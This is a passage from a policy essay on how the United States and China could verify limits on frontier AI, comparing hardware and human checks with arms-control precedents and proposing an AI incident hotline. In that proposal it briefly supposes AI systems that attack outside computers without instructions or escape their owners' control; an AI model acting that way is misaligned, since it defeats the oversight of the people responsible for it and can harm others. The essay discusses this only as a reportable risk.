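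*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use hardware, either security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six at once. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the hardware, so the survey describes what states could eventually do.

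| Possible limit | How the other side could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Factory inspections, customs records | Smuggled and stockpiled chips |
| Size of data centres | Satellites, electricity use | Many small sites |
| Size of training runs | Fingerprints from random chips | Needs tamper-proof chips |
| Tests before release | Shared test results | A laboratory can use a model itself without releasing it |
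| Use of AI to improve AI | Interviews, whistleblowers | Looks like any other computing |
| Human control of weapons | Almost nothing | A software update can remove it |

The only limits that American and Chinese leaders have endorsed are in the last row. Neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each has reason to observe those limits even without monitoring. A limit on training is different because a government might gain by breaking it.

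The closest model in arms control is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors at a chip factory could work in much the same way. But the treaty banned whole classes of missile, which had no civilian use, so finding a single one proved cheating. Chips have many civilian uses, and inspectors enforcing limits on AI would have to find one forbidden use among millions of permitted chips. The missile treaty worked for a quarter of a century, but it ended in 2019 after Washington accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

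### Terms each side could accept

Even a limit that inspectors could check would help one side more than the other. If the governments capped training runs at Grok 4's size, the largest American laboratories would have to stop growing. Moonshot's K2 Thinking used less than a hundredth as much compute, so Chinese laboratories could keep expanding for years. A freeze on the number of chips would instead preserve the American lead. Trump would reject the cap for the reason he gave in September, and Xi would probably reject the freeze.

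China's record on nuclear weapons suggests how Xi would argue against limits on AI. Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Beijing could make the same argument about AI, because China has far less compute than the United States. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which is also how Beijing describes chip controls.

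A workable deal would have to fall between the cap and the freeze, perhaps with a lower ceiling on the leader's growth and some relief from chip controls for the follower. Neither president is close to such a deal. Both governments would also have to fear the models more than they do now, or at least fear them at the same time.

### Does either side keep its word?

People who share Spalding's view of the Party will say that Beijing would sign a limit and ignore it, and there is evidence for this. Xi said beside Obama in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and by 2018 American officials were reporting Chinese missiles there. The two governments also agreed during that visit not to hack for commercial gain, and the agreement seems to have held for about a year. In the 2020 trade deal China promised to buy large amounts of American exports.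 The economist Chad Bown found that it bought less than three-fifths of what it had promised, though the pandemic made the target harder to meet.

Chinese officials also have a list of commitments they say Washington broke. In 1982 Washington said it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, and ten years later it sold the island 150 F-16 fighters. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran, which China had also signed, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. In May 2025, the day after the two governments announced a tariff truce, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American law. Beijing called the warning a breach of the truce. Washington replied that China was holding back rare earths it had promised to release, and both complaints had some merit.

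The most instructive case, though less famous, involves CFC-11, a gas used in making foam. China had agreed to stop producing it under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists noticed that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and a year later researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the excess to eastern China. Chinese officials raided factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. It is unclear who allowed the cheating, but it stopped after outsiders could prove it.

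The cases suggest that Beijing keeps agreements best when foreigners can measure the result independently and compliance requires little sacrifice. Its promises about the Spratlys and the purchases were also easy to measure, but it gained more from breaking them than it lost through embarrassment. A limit on frontier AI would be hard to measure, and keeping it would require a large sacrifice. Spalding's side is right to distrust an unverified promise from either government to keep such a limit.

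### A cheap first test

The incident channel that Trump and Xi have already agreed on would test both governments without weakening either's position in the race. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, nobody had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, sensibly calls for the governments to settle which events they must report, how fast, what they must share and what happens if one of them fails to report.

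A first agreement could fit on a page. Each government would report to the other, within 72 hours, any case in which an AI system had attacked outside computers without instructions or escaped its owner's control, and any AI error that had sent forces towards the other's ships or aircraft. Named officers would answer a hotline, which would be tested every month. The test calls matter because Beijing has refused calls before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a related case for building a habit of talking before a crisis.

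Each side could start by explaining one past case. Washington could use the cargo ship case, and Beijing would have to choose an incident of its own. Chinese officials should know of some, because since November 2025 Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. Neither side would have to hand over model weights, code or chip designs.

Outsiders would catch some failures to report. Suppose ten reportable incidents happen in a country in a year and each has a 30 per cent chance of becoming public anyway. The chance that at least one comes out is

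1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97 per cent

If Chinese censorship cuts the chance that each incident becomes public to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one does falls to about 65 per cent. The test is therefore weaker for China than for the United States, and a quiet first year from Beijing would prove little. Washington would learn a good deal if an incident that Beijing had not reported became public, and the test would require only phone calls.

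If the line works for a year, each government could then list its data centres above 100 megawatts and let the other check the list against satellite photographs. Analysts have already found many of the sites, so an honest list would reveal little, and any site left off would show up in the photographs.
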